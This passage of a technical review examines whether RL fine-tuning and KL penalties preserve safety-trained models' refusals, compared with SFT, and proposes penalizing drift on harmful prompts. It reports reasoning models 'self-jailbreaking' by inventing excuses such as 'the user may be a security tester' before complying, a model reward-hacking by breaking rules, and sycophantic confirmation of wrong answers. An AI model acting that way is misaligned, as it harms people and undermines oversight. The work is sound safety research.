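They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or using software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task they ran SFT and reinforcement learning with many settings. Reinforcement learning used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. They measured the language model's forgetting on six general benchmarks, including tests of knowledge, common sense and programming. At the same accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved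 the old skills much better than SFT did.

Training language models hundreds of times takes a lot of compute, so Shenfeld and colleagues switched to a toy problem. They first trained a small network on pictures of both digits and clothing. They then trained it only to tell even digits from odd ones, counting any even digit as a correct label for a picture of an even digit. Many policies are perfect at this task, so they could test whether the ones closer to the starting network forget less about clothing.

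They do. A quadratic curve in the KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variance in forgetting (an R² of 0.96), and runs with SFT and with reinforcement learning fell on the same curve. For the language models, the R² was 0.71. Other candidates did worse in the toy problem:

| Predictor of forgetting in the toy problem | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence on the new task, starting model first | 0.96 |
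| KL divergence on the new task, trained model first | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance on the new task | 0.80 |
| Weight change, weighted by the old task's Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Total absolute weight change | 0.34 |

The top row reverses the order of the arguments in the stated penalty. GRPO's usual estimate penalizes this reversed version by accident.

In the fourth row, the parameter change weighted by the old task's Fisher information predicted forgetting much less well than divergence on the new task did. This is surprising because the weighted change is close to the quadratic form for D_H, which should be the right quantity for small changes. Either these runs had left the region where the quadratic approximation works, or the estimate of the Fisher information was too crude.

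Shenfeld and colleagues also tested the link by intervention. In the toy problem, they could calculate which perfectly accurate labeling was closest to the starting network. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning did about as well as reinforcement learning. So the advantage comes from the policy that training produces, whichever algorithm is used.

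### Why on-policy training stays close

A theorem in *RL's Razor* explains why reinforcement learning would find nearby policies without a KL penalty. Suppose we sample responses from the current policy and keep only the correct ones. The kept responses follow the distribution closest to the current policy, in KL divergence, among all distributions that produce only correct responses. A policy-gradient step then moves the policy toward that distribution, as far as the network can represent it. Repeating the two steps leads to the always-correct policy closest to the starting one.

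The last conclusion requires the set of possible policies to be an exponential family, a class of distributions with a convenient mathematical form. Shenfeld and colleagues note that the policies a neural network can represent generally don't form such a family, so training may not reach the closest policy exactly.

For refusals, a more serious limitation is that "closest" is measured only on the new task. In the two-prompt example, the only policy that is always correct on the training prompt is the one that answers every time, so it is also the correct policy closest to the reference model. Without a penalty, training approaches this policy by raising the training prompt's logit indefinitely. The harmful prompt's logit rises half as fast, also without limit, so compliance with the harmful prompt approaches 100% even though training is approaching the closest correct policy on the training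 prompt.

### Runs that don't fit the curve

In *Retaining by Doing* (2026, first released in October 2025), Chen, Razin and colleagues also found that models forget less with reinforcement learning than with SFT. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic. When they trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama on general knowledge, SFT lowered its average score on other tasks by 38.5 points, while GRPO left it essentially unchanged.

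Their explanation is also that the training data come from the current policy. But when they checked divergence as a predictor, the correlation with forgetting was only 0.52. Squared, that is 0.27, so a straight line in the divergence would account for about a quarter of the variance. (The comparison with 0.71 isn't exact, because *RL's Razor* fitted a curve.) Some runs with similar divergence forgot very different amounts:

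| Model and training | KL divergence on the new task | Average drop on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, SFT on its own correct answers, general knowledge | 3.0 | 14.0 points |
| Llama, GRPO, general knowledge | 4.1 | 0.3 points |
| Llama, SFT on a larger model's answers, instruction following | 61.1 | 26.2 points |
| Llama, GRPO, arithmetic | 70.6 | −0.6 points (a gain) |

Much of the overall correlation comes from differences between methods, since GRPO has both low divergence and low forgetting. Among the six GRPO runs with published figures, the correlation is about −0.65. These runs don't show a positive relation, though six runs whose scores changed by less than two points can't establish a negative one. Divergence over a whole response also depends on the task and the length of the answers, so a relation could hold within each task but look noisy across several.

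Other studies have also had mixed results. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) measured divergence on the training data and forgetting in instruction following and mathematics for two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. On one dataset, larger divergence came with more forgetting, but on a set of biomedical questions the correlation was often negative. Each correlation is based on six runs. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) builds a theory of forgetting on the link between divergence on training data and forgetting, but assumes that link without deriving it.

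Divergence can also predict forgetting even when penalizing divergence does little to prevent it. Chen, Razin and colleagues compared GRPO with a KL penalty (β = 0.05) and without one (β = 0) and found a similar trade-off between learning and forgetting, except when they trained Llama models on instruction following. Luo and colleagues trained vision-language models on a sequence of tasks, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. The models trained with GRPO forgot earlier tasks, and the KL penalty made new tasks harder to learn without reducing the forgetting.

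These results are compatible with *RL's Razor*. Its curve relates forgetting to a run's final divergence, over a wide range that includes aggressive SFT. On-policy runs are already near the low end of that range, so a penalty can move them only slightly further down the curve, and it may do so by slowing learning on the new task.

### Does the link hold for refusals?

*RL's Razor* includes no benchmarks for refusals. Chen, Razin and colleagues tested on two safety datasets, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest, but report only an average over these and three other tasks. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama trained with GRPO on instruction following, that average fell by 3.4 points. The two safety scores would have fallen by an average of 8.5 points if the other three tasks didn't change, but may not have fallen at all if the other tasks got worse.

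Testing general skills is a poor substitute for testing refusals, because a model can lose many of its refusals while keeping most of its general skills. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA on 5,000 ordinary instructions. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 68.6% to 65.3%, and its score on BoolQ, a reading test, rose. But the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe response rose from 6% to 45%.

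Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) come closest to a direct test in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. They copied a partly trained model with a billion parameters and trained the copies on different text for the last 500 million tokens of pretraining. One copy got ordinary web pages, and another got safety material that included harmful scenarios, unsafe drafts and critiques of them. Both then went through identical SFT, which included refusal examples. After SFT, their scores were within about one point of each other on refusals, instruction following and general ability.

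Lu and colleagues next used GRPO, with a KL penalty toward the SFT model, to train both copies to find the greatest common divisor of two integers. The copies learned the task equally well. Refusal fell by 16.9 points in the copy previously trained on web pages and by 6.1 points in the one trained on safety material. With preference training instead of GRPO, it fell by 32.2 and 24.0 points, respectively.

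So two models with the same refusal rate, the same training task and the same kind of penalty can differ almost threefold in how much refusal they lose. They probably have different ratios of harmful-prompt to training-prompt divergence, which ordinary tests before training don't reveal. The comparison isn't decisive, because the two runs may have ended with different training-prompt divergences, though their equal accuracy makes that unlikely.

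*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) examines the same dependence by changing the safety training instead. It plots a safety score against KL divergence as safety-trained Mistral and Qwen models are fine-tuned on Alpaca. Models from one version of the safety training kept more of their score as the divergence grew. How much safety a model loses at a given divergence therefore depends on how it learned to refuse.

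### From a trend to a limit

A correlation across past runs cannot guarantee safety, because a guarantee has to cover every run that meets its conditions. Suppose a developer fits a curve to past runs and finds that a divergence of 0.05 nats goes with an average loss of one point of refusal, and that individual runs scatter around the curve with a standard deviation of three points. If the scatter is normal, about one run in 44 at that divergence will lose more than seven points. The curve would be useful for forecasting but would make a poor safety limit. It also applies only to runs like those used to fit it. A new starting model or kind of task may have a different curve, as the two copies in the experiment by Lu and colleagues probably did.

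Small divergence on training prompts would limit divergence on harmful prompts only if the harmful-prompt curvature were capped relative to the training-prompt curvature throughout training. Nobody has such a cap for a language model, and the curvature can change within 100 examples.

Shenfeld and colleagues had good reason to measure divergence on the new task. Nobody can list everything a model learned before, so measuring the change on all of it is impossible. But developers can measure the change in refusals. A developer who trained a model to refuse already has a collection of harmful prompts, and can sample responses to them before and after a run for much less than the run costs.

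## How much safety behavior has changed in experiments

Several research groups have tested models for safety before and after capability training, and have reported changes ranging from almost nothing to the loss of most refusals. The studies differ in their starting models, training methods and definitions of an unsafe answer, so their numbers aren't directly comparable.

### Six models in one average

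The most encouraging figures come from Cho and colleagues, whose theorems predict that RLVR leaves safety unchanged. They compared six models trained with RLVR on mathematics or code, each against the Qwen2.5 model it started from. They had trained three of the six themselves, using β = 0.0001 for the 7-billion-parameter models and β = 0.001 for the 32-billion-parameter model. For comparison, they also tested two models that other developers had trained with SFT on written-out reasoning.

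Each model answered 1,418 unsafe prompts, including 1,000 from the BeaverTails collection. One automatic grader scored every response from 0 (safe) to 4 (most harmful). Another, a classifier built for HarmBench, judged whether each response was harmful. The harmfulness rate is the share of responses it judged harmful. Averaged over the six RLVR models, the score fell by 0.019 and the harmfulness rate by 3.2 percentage points. For the SFT models, the score rose by 0.828 and the rate by 24.8 points.

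That contrast is far too large to be chance. But the RLVR average combines models that moved in opposite directions. Weighting each dataset's published rate by its number of prompts gives a result for each model:

| Starting model | RLVR training | Safety-trained at the start? | Harmful before | Harmful after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics, GRPO | No | 26.0% | 28.6% | +2.6 |
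| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics, GRPO | No | 59.8% | 51.0% | −8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics, REINFORCE++ | No | 59.8% | 39.4% | −20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Code, GRPO | Yes | 14.5% | 15.2% | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Mathematics, GRPO | Yes | 14.5% | 16.9% | +2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Mathematics, GRPO | Yes | 9.8% | 13.8% | +4.0 |

The changes are calculated from unrounded rates, and REINFORCE++ is another reinforcement learning algorithm. The last column averages −3.3, close to the published figure of −3.2. The average is negative only because of the two models that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model without safety training that already gave harmful responses to 60% of the prompts. The other four models all became slightly more harmful. Three of those four had safety training beforehand, and their rate of harmful responses rose by an average of 2.3 points.

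The 32-billion-parameter model changed most among those three. Its rate of harmful responses on BeaverTails rose from 0.099 to 0.157, or about 3.9 standard errors. This rise is hard to attribute to sampling error, even though it is the largest, relative to its standard error, of 30 comparisons (six models on five datasets). The model's rates on the other four datasets barely changed. The average harmfulness score also rose for both safety-trained models that went through mathematics training, by 0.09 and 0.19.

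These increases are small compared with those under SFT, so the data support the claim that RLVR weakens refusals much less than SFT does, but they don't show that RLVR leaves refusals intact.

The statistical test doesn't show that the two models are equally safe either. Cho and colleagues tested the hypothesis of no change against the alternative that harmfulness had risen, and got p-values of 0.971 for the score and 1.000 for the rate. These high p-values mean only that the data contain no sign of a rise in the average, and a study with very few prompts could easily produce them too. To establish equal safety, researchers have to choose the largest difference they would tolerate and show that the true difference is smaller.

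The published confidence intervals are more informative than the p-values. The interval for the score runs from −0.040 to 0.006, which rules out all but a tiny rise in the average. But half the models in that average never had safety training.

The harmfulness rate can also fall without the model refusing more. The HarmBench classifier doesn't count vague or very short answers as harmful, so a model can improve its rate by becoming less competent. This may have happened in the REINFORCE++ run, where the rate fell by 20 points but the average score fell by only 0.09 on the four-point scale. After training, the model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, was 57.8%. Two tables in the paper give different starting models for the run, but both models scored higher (63.6% and 77.2%).

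### How much the models learned

A training run that changes nothing will also preserve safety, so we need to know what each run achieved. The two runs in which Cho and colleagues trained safety-trained models on mathematics achieved little. SFT gave much larger gains:

| Model | MATH500 before | MATH500 after | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, RLVR | 77.2% | 76.2% | 10.0% | 16.7% |
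| 32 billion parameters, RLVR | 81.6% | 82.2% | 13.3% | 16.7% |
| 32 billion parameters, SFT (OpenThinker) | 81.6% | 93.2% | 13.3% | 60.0% |
| 32 billion parameters, SFT (s1.1) | 81.6% | 91.6% | 13.3% | 53.3% |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the RLVR gains on it amount to two extra problems for the smaller model and one for the larger. The SFT models lost far more safety than the RLVR models, but they also improved far more at mathematics. A fair comparison of safety would first match the models on accuracy.

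RLVR produced large gains in two other models, both base models. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 64.6% to 78.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 63.6% to 80.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The promise of preserved refusals is about safety-trained models that RLVR improves substantially, but none of the runs with published accuracy figures started from a safety-trained model and produced a large improvement.

### Testing for equivalence

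Elcock and colleagues fixed several of these problems. They started with four models from the Qwen and Llama families, all already safety-trained, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on mathematics and on programming, once with SFT and once with GRPO at β = 0.005, with the same amount of data for both methods. Most of the GRPO runs continued until the reward stopped rising. They then measured 15 kinds of behavior, including refusal of harmful requests, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals), truthfulness, sycophancy and willingness to be shut down.

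Four models and 15 behaviors give 60 results, each averaged over the mathematics and programming runs. The mean absolute shift from the starting model was 1.53 percentage points under RLVR and 4.96 points under SFT. For each result, the researchers also tested whether the change was within 5 points in either direction:

| Method | Equivalent to the start | Undecided | Shifted | Mean absolute shift |
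|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR, β = 0.005 | 47 | 10 | 3 | 1.53 points |
| SFT | 32 | 10 | 18 | 4.96 points |

Like the final models, intermediate checkpoints of the RLVR runs mostly stayed close to the starting model, so safety generally didn't drop sharply and then recover during training. The three RLVR results that did shift all came from the 8-billion-parameter Llama. It became better at refusing jailbreaks and endorsed fewer stereotypes, but it also hallucinated more because it answered more questions that it should have declined for lack of knowledge.

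This is the best available evidence that ordinary RLVR does little damage to safety behavior, but it is limited for refusals. Only 4 of the 60 results concern plain refusal and another 4 concern jailbreaks, so the average mostly describes other behavior. Averaging over the two tasks can also hide changes. If mathematics training lowered a score by 4 points and programming training raised it by 4, the published result would be zero.

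The 5-point margin is also wide for a behavior that starts near 100%. A fall in refusals from 98% to 94% lies within the margin but triples the number of harmful answers. With 400 test prompts, the test would probably be inconclusive for a fall of that size. The average absolute shift, by contrast, somewhat overstates the real change, because random changes on individual prompts add to it in either direction.

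Elcock and colleagues ran each combination of model, task and method only once, so their confidence intervals cover variation between test prompts but not between training runs. A second run with a different random seed could give different results.

To study refusal inside the models, they also measured the distance between the average internal activations on harmful and harmless prompts. SFT tended to shrink this distance, while RLVR mostly preserved it. Across training checkpoints, changes in the distance had a correlation of 0.81 with changes in refusal. Tracking the distance could give developers a warning sign during training that takes little compute. However, checkpoints from the same run aren't independent, so the true correlation is less certain than it would be with the same number of independent checkpoints.

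### What the penalty contributed

All the RLVR runs by Elcock and colleagues used the same nonzero KL coefficient. RLVR also trained the model on its own responses instead of reference solutions, and used a lower learning rate and fewer updates than SFT. We therefore can't tell from the difference between 1.53 and 4.96 points how much of the protection came from the penalty.

The coefficient β was only 0.005, so a divergence of one nat reduced the reward by as much as a drop of half a percentage point in accuracy would (ignoring GRPO's rescaling of rewards). It would be surprising if such a weak penalty accounted for most of the result, but only a run without the penalty could show whether it did.

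The same study does vary the coefficient under SFT. The researchers repeated the training for two of the models, each with 3 billion parameters, with a KL penalty on the mathematics and programming data. This gave 112 results, because here they counted the components of each behavior separately and didn't average over tasks.

| KL coefficient under SFT | Equivalent | Undecided | Shifted | Mean absolute shift |
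|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 | 47 | 32 | 4.68 points |
| 0.05 | 30 | 49 | 33 | 4.26 points |
| 0.1 | 35 | 50 | 27 | 3.80 points |
| 0.5 | 46 | 53 | 13 | 2.29 points |

A penalty on training prompts can reduce drift on other prompts. The strongest setting halved the average shift and cut the number of shifted results from 32 to 13. But the penalty pulls the model back toward its starting point, so it also undoes improvements.

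With a coefficient of 0.05, ten times the one in the RLVR runs, the KL penalty hardly helped SFT. With a coefficient of 0.5, a hundred times the RLVR value, the average shift was still 2.29 points. The coefficients aren't on the same scale, since RLVR's weighs divergence against reward and SFT's weighs it against the SFT loss, and the two sets of results cover different models and measures. Still, these figures suggest that most of RLVR's advantage comes from something other than the penalty. Given the experiments on general forgetting, the most likely cause is training on the model's own responses.

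It would also help to know how much the strong penalty reduced task performance. If a coefficient of 0.5 halves the drift mainly because the model learns half as much, a developer could get the same protection by training for less time.

### Other runs that vary β

*Retaining by Doing* comes closest to a direct test under reinforcement learning, because it includes GRPO runs with and without a KL penalty. Chen and colleagues conclude that the penalty isn't a major reason why reinforcement learning forgets less, but their forgetting score combines safety with other skills, so a change in refusals could go unnoticed.

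Other sweeps don't measure safety. *AGPO* (2026) trains Qwen2.5-Math-7B at three values of β and tests only mathematics. Accuracy on the MATH problems was 77.2% with no penalty, 76.8% at β = 0.0005 and 76.3% at β = 0.001. On AIME 2024, it was 30.1%, 29.2% and 28.5%. These small differences would give a developer who cares only about mathematics a slight reason to drop the penalty. A refusal test on these runs would have shown little, because the starting model gave harmful responses to 60% of prompts in the tests by Cho and colleagues.

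*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* varies β during the safety training itself. Its method looks for a policy whose safety reward stays high even after small later changes. A smaller β lets the policy change more during this training, and it produced policies that kept more of their safety reward under later fine-tuning. A weak penalty could therefore be useful while a model is learning to refuse, even if a developer wants a strong one afterwards.

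No published experiment appears to vary β in capability reinforcement learning on a safety-trained model and report refusals separately. A developer could do this fairly simply by training one model on mathematics at several values of β, including zero, stopping each run at the same accuracy, and comparing refusal rates. If accuracy weren't matched, a large β could look protective only because the model had learned less.

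Cho and colleagues did two GRPO runs on safety-trained models. Harmfulness rose more in the run with the larger β (4.0 points at β = 0.001, against 2.3 points at β = 0.0001), but the models also differed in size, so the comparison is not reliable evidence about the penalty's effect.

### Divergence on prompts outside training

The studies described so far measure behavior. Kini and colleagues, in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, also measured KL divergence on prompts that capability training doesn't cover. They sampled responses from several 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning models and compared the probability each model gave its own responses with the probability given by Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary safety-trained assistant. The prompts asked for moral judgments, were meant to elicit toxic text, or asked about events too recent for the models to know.

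| Prompts | SFT model | Distilled model | GRPO model | Ordinary assistant, from its base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent events | 294.3 | 12.3 | 8.5 | 13.4 |
| Ethics, ordinary instructions | 409.6 | 26.6 | 19.3 | 8.6 |
| Ethics, jailbreak | 430.4 | 31.8 | 22.6 | 9.5 |
| Toxicity, neutral instructions | 474.2 | 357.4 | 345.7 | 23.4 |
| Toxicity, instructions to be toxic | 473.7 | 352.3 | 345.1 | 18.9 |
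| Toxicity, instructions to avoid it | 465.2 | 330.1 | 324.9 | 16.9 |

The distilled model learned by imitating responses from a stronger reasoning model. For comparison, the last column gives the divergence between the ordinary assistant and the base model it came from. Turning a base model into an assistant produced a divergence of roughly 9 to 23 nats per response, while the reasoning models were often hundreds of nats from that assistant.

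Part of this comes from length. The divergence of a whole response is the sum of the divergences at each token, and a reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers. At a third of a nat per token, the total would reach 345 nats after about a thousand tokens.

Kini and colleagues report substantial changes in behavior. The toxicity score under neutral instructions was 17.7% for ordinary assistants, 20.3% for distilled models, 31.4% for GRPO models and 41.9% for SFT models. The share of stereotyped responses rose from 4.9% to 14.4% for GRPO models but fell slightly, to 4.5%, for SFT models. Their most striking result doesn't involve GRPO: on a set of adversarial prompts, the safety score was 80% for ordinary assistants and 20% for distilled models.

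A large divergence shows that the responses have changed, but not whether they have become less safe. Larger divergence has been interpreted as a sign of greater damage, and the SFT models fit that pattern on toxicity. But the distilled model had slightly more divergence than the GRPO model on toxicity prompts, even though distilled models as a group were less toxic. This comparison is loose because the toxicity scores average over several models of each kind, while the divergences come from only one of each.

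### Where the GRPO model came from

The comparison has a more basic problem: the GRPO model, DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, didn't start from the assistant used as its baseline. According to its model card, reproduced in FriendliAI's *DeepScaleR Overview*, it started from DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-1.5B, the distilled model in the same table. Its divergence from the ordinary assistant therefore includes all the changes from distillation, which came before the reinforcement learning.

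DeepSeek made the distilled model from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a base model, so it didn't start from the ordinary assistant either. Neither model was safety-trained to begin with, so neither column measures how much training changed a safety-trained model.

These results show no sign that the reinforcement learning step, GRPO, added to the drift. On all six kinds of prompt, the GRPO model is slightly closer to the ordinary assistant than the distilled model it came from. The divergence fell from 12.3 to 8.5 on recent events and from 357.4 to 345.7 on toxicity with neutral instructions, while accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 28.8% to 43.1%.

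We can't conclude that GRPO changed little, though. Two models can be equally far from a third and still be far from each other, and shorter responses alone could account for a small fall in divergence. Comparing DeepScaleR with its distilled parent on both divergence and safety scores would isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

The same problem may affect the other small GRPO model that Kini and colleagues tested, which was trained to write code and showed a similar rise in toxicity. Its model card, Hugging Face's *DeepCoder 1.5B Preview*, compares it with the same distilled model. If it was also trained from that model, its rise in toxicity doesn't confirm their suggestion that GRPO causes toxicity regardless of the task.

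Developers often describe a model by its last training stage, so readers can easily attribute a loss of safety to that stage when an earlier one caused it. If developers published safety scores from before and after each stage, such as SFT, preference training and RLVR, readers could see which stage caused the loss.

### Reasoning past a refusal

*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026) reports the largest losses in safety. It tested nine reasoning models trained on mathematics, science or code, using the 313 plainly harmful requests in StrongREJECT without any jailbreak attempts. The reasoning models gave unsafe answers to between 60% and 95% of the requests, compared with fewer than 5% for the comparison models.

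Many of the failures followed a pattern that Yong and Bach call self-jailbreaking. The model writes in its chain of thought that the request is harmful, then gives an unfounded reason to help anyway. When asked how to steal credit card data from a shop's customers, one model wrote that the user might be a security professional testing defenses, then supplied a plan. Other models wrote that a request was hypothetical, or that the user might live in a country with different laws. Between 20% and 60% of the unsafe answers came with at least one sentence giving such a reason.

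The models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. When asked to classify the same requests, three of the models correctly labeled 95% to 99% of them as unsafe. Guo and colleagues found similar results after SFT on ordinary instructions.

Yong and Bach tested whether the invented excuses matter by stopping one model where it wrote an excuse and having it write a different sentence instead. They measured the model's internal activations along two directions, one for compliance and one for how harmful the request seemed. The excuses raised compliance by 3.1 units and lowered perceived harmfulness by 2.9, while the replacement sentences changed neither by more than 0.2. Pushing the activations back toward "harmful" after an excuse made refusals more common again.

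Long reasoning may therefore weaken refusals through a separate mechanism. A small change in how a response begins, from an immediate refusal to several paragraphs of deliberation, creates many points at which the reasoning can lead the model to comply.

Most of the nine models, however, are weak evidence about the KL penalty, because at least five were trained with SFT alone, which teaches a model to imitate fixed responses. The clearest examples are the three s1.1 models, which started from safety-trained Qwen models and learned from about 1,000 reasoning examples. The version with 7 billion parameters lost refusals and gave unsafe answers to 80.2% of the requests.

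Other comparisons have doubtful baselines. DeepSeek built its distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which refused few requests even before distillation. Yong and Bach list two models as trained only with reinforcement learning, but note in a footnote that one of them, from NVIDIA, started from a distilled model.

The other is UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL, trained on about 47,000 mathematics problems. The paper calls its starting model only "Qwen3", a name used for both base models and safety-trained ones. If training started from a safety-trained model, this result is the strongest known counterexample to the claim that reinforcement learning on mathematics preserves refusals, but if it started from a base model, the result is little evidence about preservation.

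Yong and Bach also found that adding 50 examples of reasoning about safety to the 1,000 training examples cut unsafe answers from 80.2% to 4.9% without hurting performance on mathematics and science. About 37% of the safe responses still contained an excuse of the same kind, but the model went on to refuse.

### Why the results differ so much

The table lists the main results, with the most plausible alternative explanation for each. The last row comes from the experiment by Lu and colleagues, who trained two copies of a small model to find greatest common divisors.

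| Study and models | Training | β | Change | What could account for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues, all six RLVR models | RLVR, mathematics or code | 0.0001 or 0.001 in their own runs | Harmful responses −3.2 points | Half the models had no safety training |
| Cho and colleagues, three safety-trained models | RLVR, mathematics or code | 0.0001 or 0.001 in their own runs | Harmful responses +2.3 points | Little learned in the two mathematics runs |
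| Cho and colleagues, two SFT models | SFT on reasoning | None | Harmful responses +24.8 points | Much more learned than under RLVR |
| Elcock and colleagues, four models | RLVR, mathematics and code | 0.005 | Mean absolute shift of 1.5 points | Mostly measures behavior other than refusal |
| Elcock and colleagues, four models | SFT, mathematics and code | None | Mean absolute shift of 5.0 points | Reference solutions, higher learning rate |
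| Kini and colleagues, GRPO models | Distillation, then GRPO, in at least one model | Not reported | Toxicity +13.7 points | Distillation |
| Yong and Bach, s1.1-7B | SFT on reasoning | None | Unsafe answers from under 5% to 80% | Long reasoning, strict grading |
| Lu and colleagues, two copies of one model | GRPO, arithmetic | Above 0 | Refusals −6.1 and −16.9 points | Small model, easily lost refusals |

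The grading method alone can change these figures a lot. Cho and colleagues found that the 32-billion-parameter s1.1 model gave harmful responses to 44% of their prompts, while Yong and Bach found that it did so for at least 60% of theirs. Yong and Bach count an answer as unsafe if it contains a single useful detail, even if it is otherwise unhelpful. The HarmBench classifier requires a clear and substantial instance of the harmful behavior.

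The source of the training responses probably matters more. Every SFT row involves responses that the trained model did not generate, and safety losses are generally larger in those rows than in the RLVR rows. Elcock and colleagues made the cleanest comparison, using the same models and tasks for both methods, and found that SFT caused about three times as much drift.

The robustness of the original safety training may explain much of the rest. The model that Lu and colleagues trained had learned to refuse mainly through SFT. The models that Elcock and colleagues studied had gone through their developers' full post-training, which may have made their refusals harder to undo. The studies also differ in model size and training length, so this is a guess.

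All of these tasks were meant to reward only correct answers. The damage can be far greater when breaking a rule is rewarded more than following it. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026), a quarter of the training tasks rewarded rule-breaking this way, and after 128 updates the model broke the rules for higher reward in 97.9% of attempts on one kind of task.

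## Computing the penalty on harmful prompts as well

If refusals weaken because the KL penalty is never computed on harmful prompts, adding such prompts to training should preserve refusals. The developer would mix harmful prompts with the mathematics problems, give every response to a harmful prompt the same reward, and compute the penalty on these prompts too. In theory, this fully restores refusals on the added prompts but may do little for harmful prompts unlike them. Experimental results are mostly consistent with this, though nearly all the experiments used SFT and few measured refusals.

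### What a flat-reward prompt contributes

GRPO computes each response's advantage by comparing its reward with the group's average, so if every response gets the same reward, every advantage is zero. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which applies GRPO to a model for materials science, writes the loss for each response as an advantage term plus β times the KL estimate. When the advantage is zero, only the KL term is left.

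In the earlier two-prompt example, the harmful prompt's logit z′ starts at −4, where the policy complies with probability p′ = 1.8%. The KL term contributes a slope of

$$-\beta\,p'(1-p')\,(z'+4).$$

This is zero at the start, so the penalty can't prevent the first drift, but it pulls the policy back once drift begins. At β = 0.1, the slope is −0.0045 when z′ has risen to −3 and −0.098 when it has risen to 1. By comparison, the training prompt initially pushes z′ up with a slope of 0.125.

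Ordinary training code can remove this pull without anyone noticing. Software that drops groups with equal rewards would drop every harmful prompt. Tang and Munos showed that directly differentiating the simple log-ratio estimate, which *CatalyticMLLM* uses, produces no pull on average. A developer who keeps replacing the reference model with the latest policy, as DeepSeek did, would pull the policy toward a model that may already have stopped refusing some harmful prompts.

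The developer can also use a larger β on harmful prompts than on mathematics problems. If every response to a harmful prompt earns the same reward, a strong penalty does not lower the reward on those prompts.

### The example with both prompts in training

At β = 0.1, the best logit for the training prompt is 10 and the best logit for the harmful prompt is −4, where it started. A weight change δ that achieves both has to satisfy δ·φ = 10 and δ·φ′ = 0. Since the two feature vectors have length 1 and an overlap of 0.5, the solution is

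$$\delta = 13.33\,\varphi - 6.67\,\varphi'.$$

This change has a length of about 11.5, which is 15% longer than the change of 10φ that training makes without the harmful prompt. The policy still answers the training prompt 99.995% of the time, but it complies with the harmful prompt 1.8% of the time instead of 73%.

During training, harmful compliance rises before it falls. If half the training prompts are harmful and the steps are very small, it peaks at about 7%, when the policy answers the training prompt 97% of the time. If 1% are harmful, it peaks at about 22%. The final optimum is the same in both cases, but a developer who stops early could end up near the peak.

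The exact solution also requires that the weights can move in enough directions. Suppose they can move only along φ, as might happen with an extremely restricted adapter. Any progress on the training prompt then weakens the refusal, so the optimum is a compromise between the two. When half the training prompts are harmful, the policy answers the training prompt 98% of the time and complies with the harmful one 12% of the time. When 1% are harmful, it complies about 35% of the time. The share of harmful prompts now affects the optimum itself, as would a larger β on those prompts.

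### A harmful prompt left out of training

No developer can list every harmful request, so the more important case is a third prompt that never appears in training. Suppose it is also harmful, starts at logit −4, and has an overlap of 0.5 with the training prompt. Its final compliance depends on its overlap with the harmful prompt that training does include:

| Overlap with the included harmful prompt | Final logit | Compliance |
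|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 1.8% |
| 0.9 | −3.3 | 3.4% |
| 0.75 | −2.3 | 9% |
| 0.5 | −0.7 | 34% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 73% |
| 0 | 2.7 | 94% |

Without any harmful prompt in training, compliance would be 73%, so an overlap of 0.25 gives no protection, and a smaller overlap raises compliance above that level. Training uses a larger multiple of the training feature (13.33 instead of 10) to learn the task while preserving one refusal, and a prompt that doesn't share the offsetting part gets the full effect of that larger multiple.

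If safety gradients occupy only a few directions, as *Safety at One Shot* reports, most harmful prompts may belong near the top of this table. But *Selective Generalization*, by Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, shows that the protection can be narrow. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to find greatest common divisors, using examples in which the user sometimes proposed an answer, always a correct one. The model got better at the task, but it also began to confirm users' wrong answers about divisors, other mathematics, capital cities and medicine. The researchers tried to prevent this by adding examples of an assistant correcting the user, but only corrections about greatest common divisors reduced the false confirmations on that subject.

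Their toy experiment had similar results. A model learned to assign colors to points by a rule that depended on a word given with each point. The researchers then reversed the colors for words expressing positive emotions, and accuracy on every other category of word fell to zero. Adding one word from another category usually restored accuracy on little beyond that word, while adding five also improved accuracy on other categories. Accuracy recovered fastest on random strings, the category least like the new task, and slowest on words for negative emotions.

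This may be because the weights have to move further to separate a protected prompt from the training prompt when the two have more similar feature vectors. In the example, raising the overlap between the training prompt and the included harmful prompt from 0.5 to 0.9 would increase the length of the weight change from 11.5 to 22.9.

### Penalties and rehearsal outside the task

Developers have long added other text to reinforcement learning to limit its side effects. In 2022, OpenAI mixed gradients from ordinary pretraining text into the updates for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences. This reduced the drop in performance on standard language benchmarks. The pretraining term rewarded the model for predicting the text, whereas a KL penalty would have penalized it for diverging from the reference model.

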